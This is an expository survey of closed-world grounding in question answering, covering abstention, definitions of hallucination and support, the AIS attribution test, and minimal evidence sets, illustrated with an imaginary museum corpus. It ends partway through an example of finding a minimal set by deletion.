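# Closed-World Grounding in Question Answering: Answers Derived Only from Supplied Documents

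## What it means to answer only from supplied documents

Closed-world grounding requires every claim in a language model's answer to follow from a fixed set of documents (the corpus) supplied with the question. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can judge supported or unsupported. The model may not add facts from its training, even correct ones. If the corpus does not contain the answer, the model should say so, which researchers call abstention.

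### Memory and supplied text

During training, a model stores a good deal of information about the world, called its parametric knowledge, in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) measured how well a model can answer questions from this knowledge alone. The researchers further trained T5, a Google model that comes in several sizes, to answer questions with no accompanying text. On a set of quiz-league questions, the smallest version they tested (220 million weights) got 29.1% right and the largest (11 billion) got 50.1%. The paper also notes that nobody can see where such an answer came from, and that a model with low confidence makes up realistic-looking answers.

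The other source is the prompt, the text that a user or another program gives the model. Google Cloud's *Add contextual information*, a page of advice for developers, illustrates the difference with a disconnected Wi-Fi router whose light is blinking yellow. Given only the question, the model returned generic tips such as changing the Wi-Fi channel. Google advises pasting the router's troubleshooting guide into the prompt and telling the model to respond using only the text provided.

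Pasting works when somebody knows which document to paste. For larger collections, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the choice. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, arranged so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists. For each new question it fetched the closest chunks (five or ten of them during training) and passed them, with the question, to a generator, the model that writes the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the fetched chunks z:

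p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how well the chunk matches the question. The second is how likely the generator is to write y given the question and the chunk.

This formula doesn't exclude parametric knowledge, because the generator's weights still hold what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues saw this when their system generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*. One document strongly influenced the first word, but no single document stood out after that, and the same generator could complete the title from "The Sun" without retrieval. They also looked at questions from Google searches for which none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. The system answered 11.8% of these correctly, while a system that can only copy text from the passages would have scored zero. They counted this as a merit, but under closed-world grounding most of those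 correct answers would be faults, except where the passages held enough clues to work out the answer.

### Closed-book, open-book and closed-world answering

Roberts and colleagues compared question answering to a closed-book exam when the model must answer from its weights alone, and to an open-book exam when it may look things up. Reading comprehension, where the model is given the passage that contains the answer, is the easiest kind of open-book exam.

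A model given a document can still answer from what it learned in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares small models of several sizes with and without a passage containing the answer. Accuracy without the passage rose with model size. The passage helped every model, but the relative gain shrank, on average, as the models grew. So when a large model is given a document and answers correctly, that is weak evidence that it got the answer from the document.

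Closed-world answering is an open-book exam that gives no marks for anything outside the book. The model may, and must, use its command of English to read the corpus. It may not bring in facts. Take a corpus of four sentences about an imaginary museum:

- A: "The Harbour Museum opened in 1931 and was rebuilt in 1988."
- B: "The Harbour Museum stands on Pier 4."
- C: "Pier 4 is in the Old Docks district."
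- D: "The Harbour Museum is in the Old Docks district."

If a user asks which district the museum is in, "The Old Docks district" is a grounded answer because it appears in D and also follows from B and C together. If the user asks what the museum exhibits, "Ships and the history of the port" is an unsupported answer. It is a sensible guess and may well be right, since harbour museums tend to exhibit these things, but none of the four sentences is about the exhibits. The correct response is an abstention, such as "The documents contain nothing about the museum's exhibits." A closed-book or open-book examiner would instead check whether the guess is true.

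Answering from a supplied document and answering from memory are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately, along with web search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on memory and 62.1% on the supplied document, while OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and 36.2%. The tests differ in difficulty, so comparing one model's two scores means little, but o3 scored higher than Claude on memory and lower on the supplied document.

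### Who wants answers of this kind

Companies that use a model to answer questions from their own records are the obvious customers for closed-world grounding. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) describes the implicit contract of such a product as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". An employee who asks about the refund policy wants this firm's policy, and what the model has learned about refund policies in general can only interfere with the answer.

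Law and medicine have a similar need for answers drawn only from supplied documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test whose prompts forbid outside knowledge. The test draws 29.0% of its material from medicine, 22.2% from law and 18.1% from finance, though these shares reflect what its makers chose to collect and are only a rough guide to demand. One prompt supplies a text on how federal courts have treated medical marijuana cases and asks what the First Circuit concluded. Another supplies a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40 and asks for its outcomes. A model has also learned about age and pregnancy from its training data, and if it includes any of that in the summary, the reader will credit the hospital with findings it never made.

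A document's failure to answer a question can itself be useful information. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 questions that a company's privacy policy left unanswered. Of the questions that were relevant and clearly put, 95.7% concerned something a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover. Telling a user that the policy does not cover their question therefore informs them about the company, while answering with what privacy policies usually promise would mislead them.

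Some readers use sources that are disputed or plainly false. A historian with a propaganda leaflet, for example, wants to know what is in the leaflet. Models can fail to answer from such a source alone. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contains a premise such as crabs being fictional, the model may fall back on its training data. The guide recommends declaring the supplied context the only source of truth for the session.

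Instructions to answer only from supplied documents do not always work. Do Rosario and colleagues collected 1,000 web documents for 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer. They asked three commercial RAG products those 18 questions three times each. Google's product answered 53 times out of 54, despite instructions to use only the documents and to decline otherwise. OpenAI's, with the same instructions, answered 12 times. The third product, which was not instructed to decline, answered 9 times. The ranking deserves little weight because the third product belongs to the researchers' own company and 18 questions is a very small sample. More importantly, 33 of Google's 53 answers were correct, so an ordinary accuracy score would have given them full credit even though the documents lacked the answers.

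A more drastic approach is to limit the facts a model learns in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text for this purpose. On one closed-book test, such a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 3.9%, while its counterpart trained on ordinary text scored 34.7%.

### Where the requirement came from

The idea that a system should decline when the text lacks an answer took hold in reading-comprehension research. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) paired questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, and in its first version every paragraph contained the answer. A system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that it answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this with SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs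 could not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph does not give, and a system that only looks for a related phrase could wrongly choose the Act.

For unanswerable questions, abstaining scored 1 and any other response scored 0. Across all questions, the best system at the time scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, down from 85.8 on the first version of the dataset. People scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer in the passage.

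The scoring rule already applied the closed-world standard. For example, one paragraph reports that researchers traced the Black Death to a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. Correctly naming the discoverer would score zero, because the paragraph does not give the name. This hardly came up in 2018, when the systems under test could only copy phrases out of the paragraph, but it comes up constantly with models that write freely. Newer test sets have kept the unanswerable questions. In *CLAPNQ*, which Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues assembled for testing RAG systems, nearly half of the questions come with a passage that does not contain the answer.

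The vocabulary came from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare each of 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries, four by machines and one by the journalist. They counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely rival. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination. Another correctly dated the election to 2016, but this was an extrinsic hallucination because the year appears nowhere in the article.

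A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and neither guarantees the other. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a model that answers "the capital is Canberra" when nothing in its evidence contains that fact. The answer is factual but not faithful. A faithful answer can also be false if the evidence is bad.

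More than 70% of the summaries in the BBC study contained a hallucination. The rate was no lower for summaries written by journalists, at 76.9%, because the journalists had added things they knew. Maynez and colleagues argued that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game, and that a true addition is acceptable if it improves the summary. They also noted that the field had no consensus on this. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that true additions could make summaries better. Closed-world grounding rejects unsupported additions even when they are true. This made little practical difference in 2020, when over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were false. It matters more now that a model's unsupported answers can be right more often than not, as Google's were in the test with the 18 missing answers.

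The meanings of the older terms have since shifted. *HalluGuard* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as a claim that contradicts the context and an extrinsic one as a claim that cannot be verified from it. By that definition, "former London mayor" would probably count as extrinsic, since the article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan once held the office. The difference does not matter for closed-world grounding, because the corpus supports neither kind of claim.

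OpenAI brought the standard to general-purpose assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human ratings. They called tasks "closed-domain" if the output should contain only information from the input, as in summarising a text or answering questions about it. On these tasks, human labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguished closed-domain hallucination, which is adding information that was not in the given context, from open-domain hallucination, which is confidently stating falsehoods about the world. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucination and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain hallucination.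 GPT-4 was itself one of the graders in the closed-domain test.

*HalluHard* (2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that neither the documents nor the model's parametric knowledge supports, so a correct answer recalled from training is not a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats such differences in definition as disagreements about the reference source, and recommends that the makers of each test name theirs, such as a Wikipedia snapshot, a set of clinical guidelines or a collection of source documents. In closed-world grounding, the only reference source is the supplied corpus.

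## When a claim follows from the documents and when it is a hallucination

### Closed facts and closed sources

The phrase "closed world" comes from database logic, where it means something else. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) considers programs that answer questions by proving statements from a store of facts. If a program finds no proof of a statement, it concludes nothing under the open-world assumption, because the fact may be missing from the store. Under the closed-world assumption, it concludes that the statement is false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight does not connect them.

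For a database DB, the closed-world assumption adds the negation of every simple statement p that DB does not prove:

DB′ = DB ∪ {not p : DB does not prove p}

The closed-world assumption saves a lot of typing because nobody has to enter negative facts. Reiter imagines a database of four teachers and three students that lists only the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the open-world assumption, the program cannot name anyone who does not teach student B until somebody enters the eight pairs that do not hold. Under the closed-world assumption, it can immediately name two such teachers. But as Reiter stressed, the assumption requires total knowledge of the subject. An airline has that knowledge about its own flights.

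Most document collections are very different from a flight database. Suppose a user asks whether the Harbour Museum charges for entry. None of the four sentences about the museum is about charges, so Reiter's rule yields "no". The rule also yields "no" if the user asks whether entry is free. Reiter knew of the general problem. If a database holds "P or Q" but proves neither P nor Q, the rule denies both and contradicts the database. He showed that this contradiction cannot arise in consistent Horn databases, which exclude either-or statements of this sort, but ordinary prose contains many of them.

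Closed-world grounding restricts which sources a model may use, but it doesn't make whatever they omit false. If the documents don't mention whether the museum charges for entry, the model may not assert that it does or that it doesn't. The grounded answer is "The documents contain nothing about entry charges." In Reiter's terms this is open-world reasoning over a fixed database, so the name "closed-world grounding" is a little unfortunate. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses "closed world" differently, for a world that a model's training data adequately represent, a definition that doesn't involve supplied documents.

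### What it takes to support a claim

The strictest way to define support is as logical consequence, meaning that passages support a claim if they could not be true while the claim was false. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows that this definition is too generous in some cases and too strict in others. Every claim follows from a text that contradicts itself, because such a text can never be true. A text that both asserts and denies that Oswego is New York's capital therefore implies that El Paso is the capital of Texas. A mathematical theorem also follows from its axioms even if nobody has found the proof. On the other hand, "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could come to belong to another country. Nor does "Most of the passengers survived" imply that some died, although readers take it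 that way.

Textual entailment relies on a reader's judgment instead of logical proof. The guidelines in *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), written for a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, use the definition that had become standard, under which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. The reader may use the surrounding document. In one example, a newspaper report about "the Texan" and "his first Tour win" entails that Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner, because earlier sentences make clear who the Texan is and which Tour he won.

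Korman and colleagues found faults in this definition too. A reader of "Lions are dangerous" will infer that they are reading something, and a reader of "All your base are belong to us" will infer that the writer is not a native speaker, but neither inference comes from what the text asserts. Their own definition covers only what a typical reader would be justified in inferring from the proposition the text expresses. The word "justified" matters for grounding because readers jump to conclusions. Many people who read that the Harbour Museum "was rebuilt in 1988" will suppose that something had destroyed it, but the sentence gives no reason for the rebuilding.

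"Most likely true" is also too weak a standard for closed-world grounding. A museum on a pier most likely has a view of the water, but a careful reader of the four sentences does not have to accept that it does. Asking whether a reader would have to accept the claim is therefore a stricter test than textual entailment, because it excludes good guesses, but a looser one than logical consequence, because it allows for the way people use language.

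In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) sorted the inferences readers draw from a text. Some are entailments, some are presuppositions (a museum that was rebuilt must have existed before), and some are conversational implicatures ("most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died). These three kinds all depend on how language works, and the researchers considered them well defined. They were less satisfied with the fourth kind, inferences from generally available world knowledge.

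### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the reader's judgement into a test that annotators can apply. The annotator puts "According to P" in front of the system's sentence, where P is the passage offered as evidence, and decides whether the result is right. The researchers call a sentence that passes Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The full definition has four conditions:

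1. The system provides P, one or more parts of some corpus, along with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Written out in full, the sentence is a statement that a reader can understand without the conversation.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P," followed by the written-out statement.

A sentence that depends on context must be written out in full before it can be checked. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The annotator first expands this reply to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", which linguists call its explicature. A passage that gives the release date and Harrison's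 birthday, 25 February 1943, supports the expanded version. If the system had replied "it was 25", the sentence would have failed before anyone looked at the source, because its meaning would have been too unclear. The definition also fixes the time of speaking, because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true on some dates and false on others.

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether an output was clear before they saw the source, because people who can see the source tend to forgive unclear sentences. The annotators then judged whether the source supported everything in the output. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all counted as failures, and one unsupported part failed the whole output. Five annotators judged each example, since some cases leave room for disagreement.

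Unlike support, AIS requires the system to offer a passage, so it also tests attribution. An answer can be fully grounded and still fail because it has no citation. Neither AIS nor support tests whether the passage is true, and Rashkin and colleagues recommend measuring source quality separately.

### How much background knowledge to allow

Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, but their own examples show how hard that is. The Harrison passage refers to "his debut solo album", and a reader who takes "his" to mean Harrison's relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. A definition of grounding therefore has to specify what background knowledge a reader may use.

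Let C be the corpus, claims(a) the claims in an answer a, and K the permitted background knowledge. The answer is grounded if

C ∪ K ⊨ c for every c in claims(a)

Here ⊨ means that a careful reader given the left side would have to accept the right side. Any claim that fails this test is a closed-world hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula, without K, to define "reference faithfulness". They point out that failing to support a claim is weaker than contradicting it. The museum corpus contradicts "The museum opened in 1950" and merely fails to support "The museum exhibits ships", but both are hallucinations under the formula.

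The choice of K changes the verdict on a good many claims about the museum:

| Claim | K = language only | K also includes arithmetic | K also includes common knowledge | K also includes specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is in the Old Docks district | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| The rebuilding came 57 years after the opening | unsupported | supported | supported | supported |
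| The museum opened before the Second World War | unsupported | unsupported | supported | supported |
| The port authority runs the museum | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | supported |

If a model has correctly learned that the port authority runs every museum in the Old Docks, and that fact is in K, then the claim about the port authority follows from that fact and sentence D ("The Harbour Museum is in the Old Docks district"). But a user who supplied four sentences and asked for an answer from them alone would be surprised to see the claim.

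Keeping K small is a better safeguard than the proviso in NIST's guidelines, which requires that the text and K together entail the statement and that K alone does not. The proviso rules out pure recall but still allows the port authority claim, because the model's knowledge yields that claim only once sentence D has placed the museum in the district. The proviso can also exclude too much. Taken literally, it means that a document stating that Paris is in France would not support that claim for a reader who already knew it.

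Whether a claim follows from the documents is partly a matter of judgement. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a system that gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know from elsewhere that these three films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions, which the source specifies only for the first film.

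One workable rule is to allow knowledge that helps a reader understand a passage, but not knowledge that adds a premise to it. Knowing that George is a man's name only helps the reader see whom the passage is about, while knowing which films belong to the trilogy adds a premise. Under this rule, a strict K would contain only language, arithmetic and the calendar, and "The museum opened before the Second World War" would be a hallucination. Many readers will find that pedantic, and a test can reasonably allow common knowledge if its makers publish what they allow. Otherwise, two tests can give opposite verdicts on the same answer without readers being able to tell why.

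### Hard cases

A correct guess about the museum's exhibits is still unsupported, and annotators have marked such claims as hallucinations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces an example labeled "Have Hallucination", in which an answer about sesame milk described grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing them with water, and cited a passage. The annotator noted that this "might be correct" but that the passages did not directly state the method.

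A claim can also be grounded but false. If the museum opened in 1913 and sentence A gives the year as 1931 by mistake, then "The museum opened in 1931" is false, but the document supports it. NIST's example has since become a case of this kind. Cycling's governing body stripped Armstrong of his seven Tour titles in 2012, but the old newspaper reports still support the claim that he is a Tour de France winner. In such cases the error is in the corpus, and a grounded system will repeat it.

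A claim calculated from the documents can be more precise than they support. Sentence A gives the museum's opening as 1931 and its rebuilding as 1988, so in ordinary usage the rebuilding came 57 years after the opening. "At least 57 full years" is unsupported because the museum could have opened in December 1931 and been rebuilt in January 1988, little more than 56 years later. The Harrison passage avoids this problem because it gives his exact birthday and the month of the release.

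Logical consequence is the wrong test of support when documents contradict each other. Suppose we add sentence E, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1934," to the corpus, which already supports 1931. If support meant logical consequence, the corpus would now support every claim, including ones that no document mentions. A careful reader would not accept those claims, and would also stop accepting 1931. Adding a document can therefore remove support for a claim, and Korman and colleagues call this kind of support nonmonotonic. The grounded answer gives both dates and the source of each.

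Checking only the cited passage will miss the conflict, because "According to A, the museum opened in 1931" and "According to E, the museum opened in 1934" both pass the AIS test. A checker has to search the rest of the corpus for contrary evidence. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small models to judge whether a document contains the answer to a question. They list contradictions within the document as a case their method does not handle.

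A claim of absence can be about the documents or about the world they describe, and the two are easy to confuse. If the documents never mention a café, the answer "The documents contain nothing about a café" is correct, though no single passage can serve as its evidence. The answer "The museum has no café" is unsupported. A corpus can support that second answer if it includes a complete list. From the sentence "The museum's only facilities are a cloakroom and a shop", it follows that there is no café. Reiter's rule then works for facilities, because the text supplies the complete knowledge that the rule requires.

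Finally, a model can reach a correct answer from the wrong source. It might answer "the Old Docks district" and cite sentence A, which contains only dates. The answer is grounded because the corpus supports it, but it fails AIS because the citation is wrong. The model might also cite sentence D correctly but have recalled the district from its training. The formula can't detect this because it depends only on the answer and the corpus. To detect recall, a researcher has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing the district in the documents and asking again.

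### A unified definition

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first posted in December 2025, defines four terms for stating choices like these. The reference world model specifies what counts as true for the task. The view function selects the part of that world available for a given question. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. The truth function then marks each claim in the answer as true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

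In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people.

The reference world is the whole retrieval corpus plus general knowledge. The view contains the retrieved document and leaves the remaining knowledge implicit. Under the conflict policy, retrieved documents override both the model's memory and the user's premise. The truth function marks the capital and its location as false because the document rules out a real capital. It marks the population as unknown because no document gives one. The answer contains a hallucination because it includes Freedstadt.

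An answer containing only the invented population would have no hallucination under the unified definition, but it would have one under closed-world grounding. The same is true of "The museum exhibits ships", which the four sentences neither support nor contradict. The difference between the definitions is large because unsupported additions often contradict nothing in the documents.

The gap closes if we judge each claim against the contents of the corpus instead of the museum itself, as if the claim began "According to the documents". "According to the documents, the museum exhibits ships" is false. Apart from borderline readings, no claim is unknown, because anyone can read the whole corpus. Reiter's presumption of total knowledge holds for the contents of a fixed corpus, so his closed-world rule is right for claims about what the documents contain, even though it is wrong for claims about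 the museum.

*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on the unified definition, also counts only contradictions as hallucinations. It uses artificial settings such as chess, where a program can work out the correct verdict on each claim. Leading models made hardly any errors about what they had directly observed, but they still had trouble remembering earlier observations and predicting the effects of actions.

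### Letting the model combine documents with its own knowledge

Many researchers want something looser than closed-world grounding. Abbes and colleagues write that a model should ideally answer when the context and its parametric knowledge are together sufficient. Yet they measure groundedness by whether the document supports the question "irrespective of the model's prior knowledge". The two standards can require different responses. If the corpus has only sentence B, which puts the museum on Pier 4, and a user asks for the district, a model that has learned where Pier 4 is should answer if its own knowledge counts and abstain if only the document does.

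*FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes a method in which the model first writes down what it believes about the question as separate facts. The method compares these facts with the retrieved text to find conflicts, and the model reasons about the conflicts before it answers. The paper argues that suppressing parametric knowledge to keep a model close to the text, as earlier methods do, makes the model more likely to misread the text. It reports more accurate and faithful answers than the strongest competing methods.

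The argument about misreading is plausible, because a model needs much of what it has learned to interpret a document at all. It is also compatible with closed-world grounding, which restricts the claims in the answer but not the reasoning that precedes it. A model may use its memory to identify a likely error in a document, and it breaks the rule only if it then answers from memory.

*HalluHard*, which accepts support from either the documents or the model's knowledge, objects instead that tests of grounding in a supplied context largely measure whether a model can follow the instruction to use only that context. This seems right, but a user who gives that instruction wants to know whether the model can follow it.

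### Whether a true statement should count as a hallucination

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argues that researchers should treat true additions differently from false ones. Its example is a news article on asylum seekers that quotes "Mr Juncker". A machine-written summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contained neither his title nor his first name, but both were correct and helpful to a reader.

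The researchers measured how common such additions were by checking 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and non-factual, and 55 misused material from the article. So about 51% of the additions from outside the article were true. The share may be a little higher, because the annotators marked an addition as non-factual if they found nothing online to settle it. Maynez and colleagues had reported a far lower share a year earlier, when they judged larger pieces of text from older systems. They too found that additions were true most often in summaries by pretrained models.

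These figures show that true additions are common, but that is a weak reason to leave additions in, because a reader who has only the summary and the article cannot tell which half is true. Newer systems are not reliable either. Google's product gave a mix of right and wrong answers to the 18 questions whose documents lacked the answer.

Cao and colleagues proposed a filter that compares how probable a language model finds each name or number without the article and how probable another model finds it with the article. If the article hardly raised the probability, the item was more likely to be false. A simple classifier used the two probabilities, together with whether the item appeared in the article, to judge whether the item was supported and whether it was true. It was right about support 93.1% of the time, but just looking for the item's words in the article scored 92.9%. It was right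 about truth 91.0% of the time, in a collection where calling every item true would have scored about 85%. For these summaries, at least, simple word matching was almost as good as the classifier at finding unsupported items, while judging their truth took a more complex method and yielded a smaller gain.

Strictness is easiest to justify when someone will act on what a particular document contains. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides for late delivery wants the terms of that contract. If the model adds that the buyer may claim damages, the addition may be correct as general law, but it misdescribes the contract, and the lawyer may look for a clause that does not exist. Even additions that only identify something, as in the Juncker summary, are riskier in such settings. In a patient's notes, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and a model that writes out the wrong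 one misstates the diagnosis.

Strict grounding can also do harm. Suppose a patient's notes list warfarin on one page and aspirin on another, and no document warns that taking both raises the risk of bleeding. If a doctor asks what the patient takes, a strictly grounded model lists both drugs but leaves out the warning, which the doctor would want. The obvious remedy is to give the warning separately and label it as coming from outside the notes. This still breaks the rule that every claim must follow from the corpus, but the label keeps the reader from mistaking the warning for part of the record, and most of the harm that strict grounding guards against comes from unlabeled additions.

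Part of the dispute is about the word "hallucination". Valjakka and colleagues use a second criterion, which counts an answer as factually incorrect if the reference contradicts one of its claims or if a specific claim in it is untrue. This criterion and reference faithfulness lead to the same judgment of a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, because the detail is unfaithful to the reference but not factually incorrect.

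Whether a test checks for factual correctness or faithfulness changes which answers it marks as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues had an annotator label 900 answers for factual correctness and seven language models judge the same answers. For most pairings of a judge with an answering model, the judge agreed better with the annotator when asked about factual correctness than when asked about faithfulness. The study concerned tests of general knowledge, where a judge of faithfulness marks good answers as hallucinated. In a test of closed-world grounding, a judge of factual correctness would instead accept the true but unsupported claims that the test is meant to catch.

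## Minimal evidence sets and why they make checking possible

### Supporting, minimal and smallest sets

An answer is grounded if the corpus as a whole supports each of its claims, but nobody wants to reread a whole corpus to check one claim. A reader needs to know which passages do the supporting. A set S of passages is a supporting set for a claim c if

S ∪ K ⊨ c

so that a careful reader who had only S and the permitted background knowledge K would have to accept c. A minimal evidence set is a supporting set that stops supporting the claim if it loses any one passage. A smallest set is a supporting set with as few passages as possible.

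The four original sentences about the Harbour Museum have 16 subsets, and ten of them support the claim that the museum is in the Old Docks district. Eight of the ten contain D, which states the claim outright. The other two are {B, C}, where one sentence places the museum on Pier 4 and the other places Pier 4 in the Old Docks, and {A, B, C}, which adds the museum's dates unnecessarily. The only minimal sets are {D} and {B, C}, and {D} is the smallest.

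A smallest set is always minimal, because if it contained an unneeded passage, removing that passage would leave a smaller set. But a minimal set isn't always a smallest one, since {B, C} is minimal but larger than {D}. {B, C} isn't necessarily worse evidence. A reader might well prefer it if B and C came from the city's property register and D came from a tourist leaflet.

Minimal sets are useful for checking because they take little work to verify. If a system presents k passages as a minimal evidence set, a checker (a program or model that judges support) can confirm this with k + 1 judgements, one on the full set and one on each set left after removing a single passage. The number doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so {B, C} would take three judgements whether it came from four sentences or a million documents. Confirming that a set is the smallest possible is much harder, because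 the checker has to rule out every smaller set in the corpus.

### Witnesses in databases

Database researchers had this idea first. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) described how to trace a query's result back to the records it came from. One method, why-provenance, lists combinations of records that put an item in the result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates it with a travel website that keeps one table of agencies and another of tours. The result of a query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour includes BayTours. BayTours has one record in the agency table (t1) and two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz (t5) and one to Monterey (t6).

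A witness is a set of records sufficient to put BayTours in the result. The minimal witnesses are {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. An older method called lineage would return the single set {t1, t5, t6}, which does not show that only one of the two tours, t5 or t6, is needed. Listing every witness does not help either, because adding any irrelevant record to a witness makes another witness, so their number can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Rewriting the query in an equivalent form also leaves the minimal witnesses unchanged, but it can change the why-provenance.

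A database program can work out witnesses from the query, because the query specifies each operation. When a language model reads a file and answers a question in English, there is no such specification to inspect. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) therefore treat the model as a black box. They look for evidence by giving the model parts of the text and testing which parts are enough to produce the answer.

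### Evidence sets in fact-checking data

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) collected evidence sets for text on a large scale. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and labeled each one supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one describing that county as the most populous. About 17% of the claims need several sentences in combination, and a system gets credit for such a claim only if it returns a complete set.

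Annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim. Thorne and colleagues told them to be strict about outside knowledge. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships.

The recorded evidence was incomplete. A second group of annotators, with no suggested time limit, searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Measured against their findings, 95.42% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had chosen were correct, but those annotators had found only 72.36% of the usable sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one annotator in the second group added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. A system can therefore easily find a valid minimal set that no annotator recorded. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*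 (2018) reports that the organizers later had annotators assess any new evidence that competing systems returned, and used it to extend the test data.

Annotators for SciFact, a 2020 collection of biomedical claims, were explicitly asked for minimal evidence sets. But as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, its scoring did not penalize extra sentences. Developers also trained their models on the union of the sets that different annotators had chosen, which has the same fault as lineage. In the museum corpus, the union would be {B, C, D}, which hides the fact that D alone is sufficient.

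### Finding a minimal set by deletion

Given a checker, the simplest way to find a minimal evidence set is to throw passages out one at a time:

1. Give the checker all n passages. If they don't support the claim, stop.
2. Take out one passage and ask the checker about the rest.
3. If the rest still support the claim, discard the passage for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for every other passage. The passages left at the end are a minimal evidence set.

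On the museum corpus the method takes five calls to the checker:

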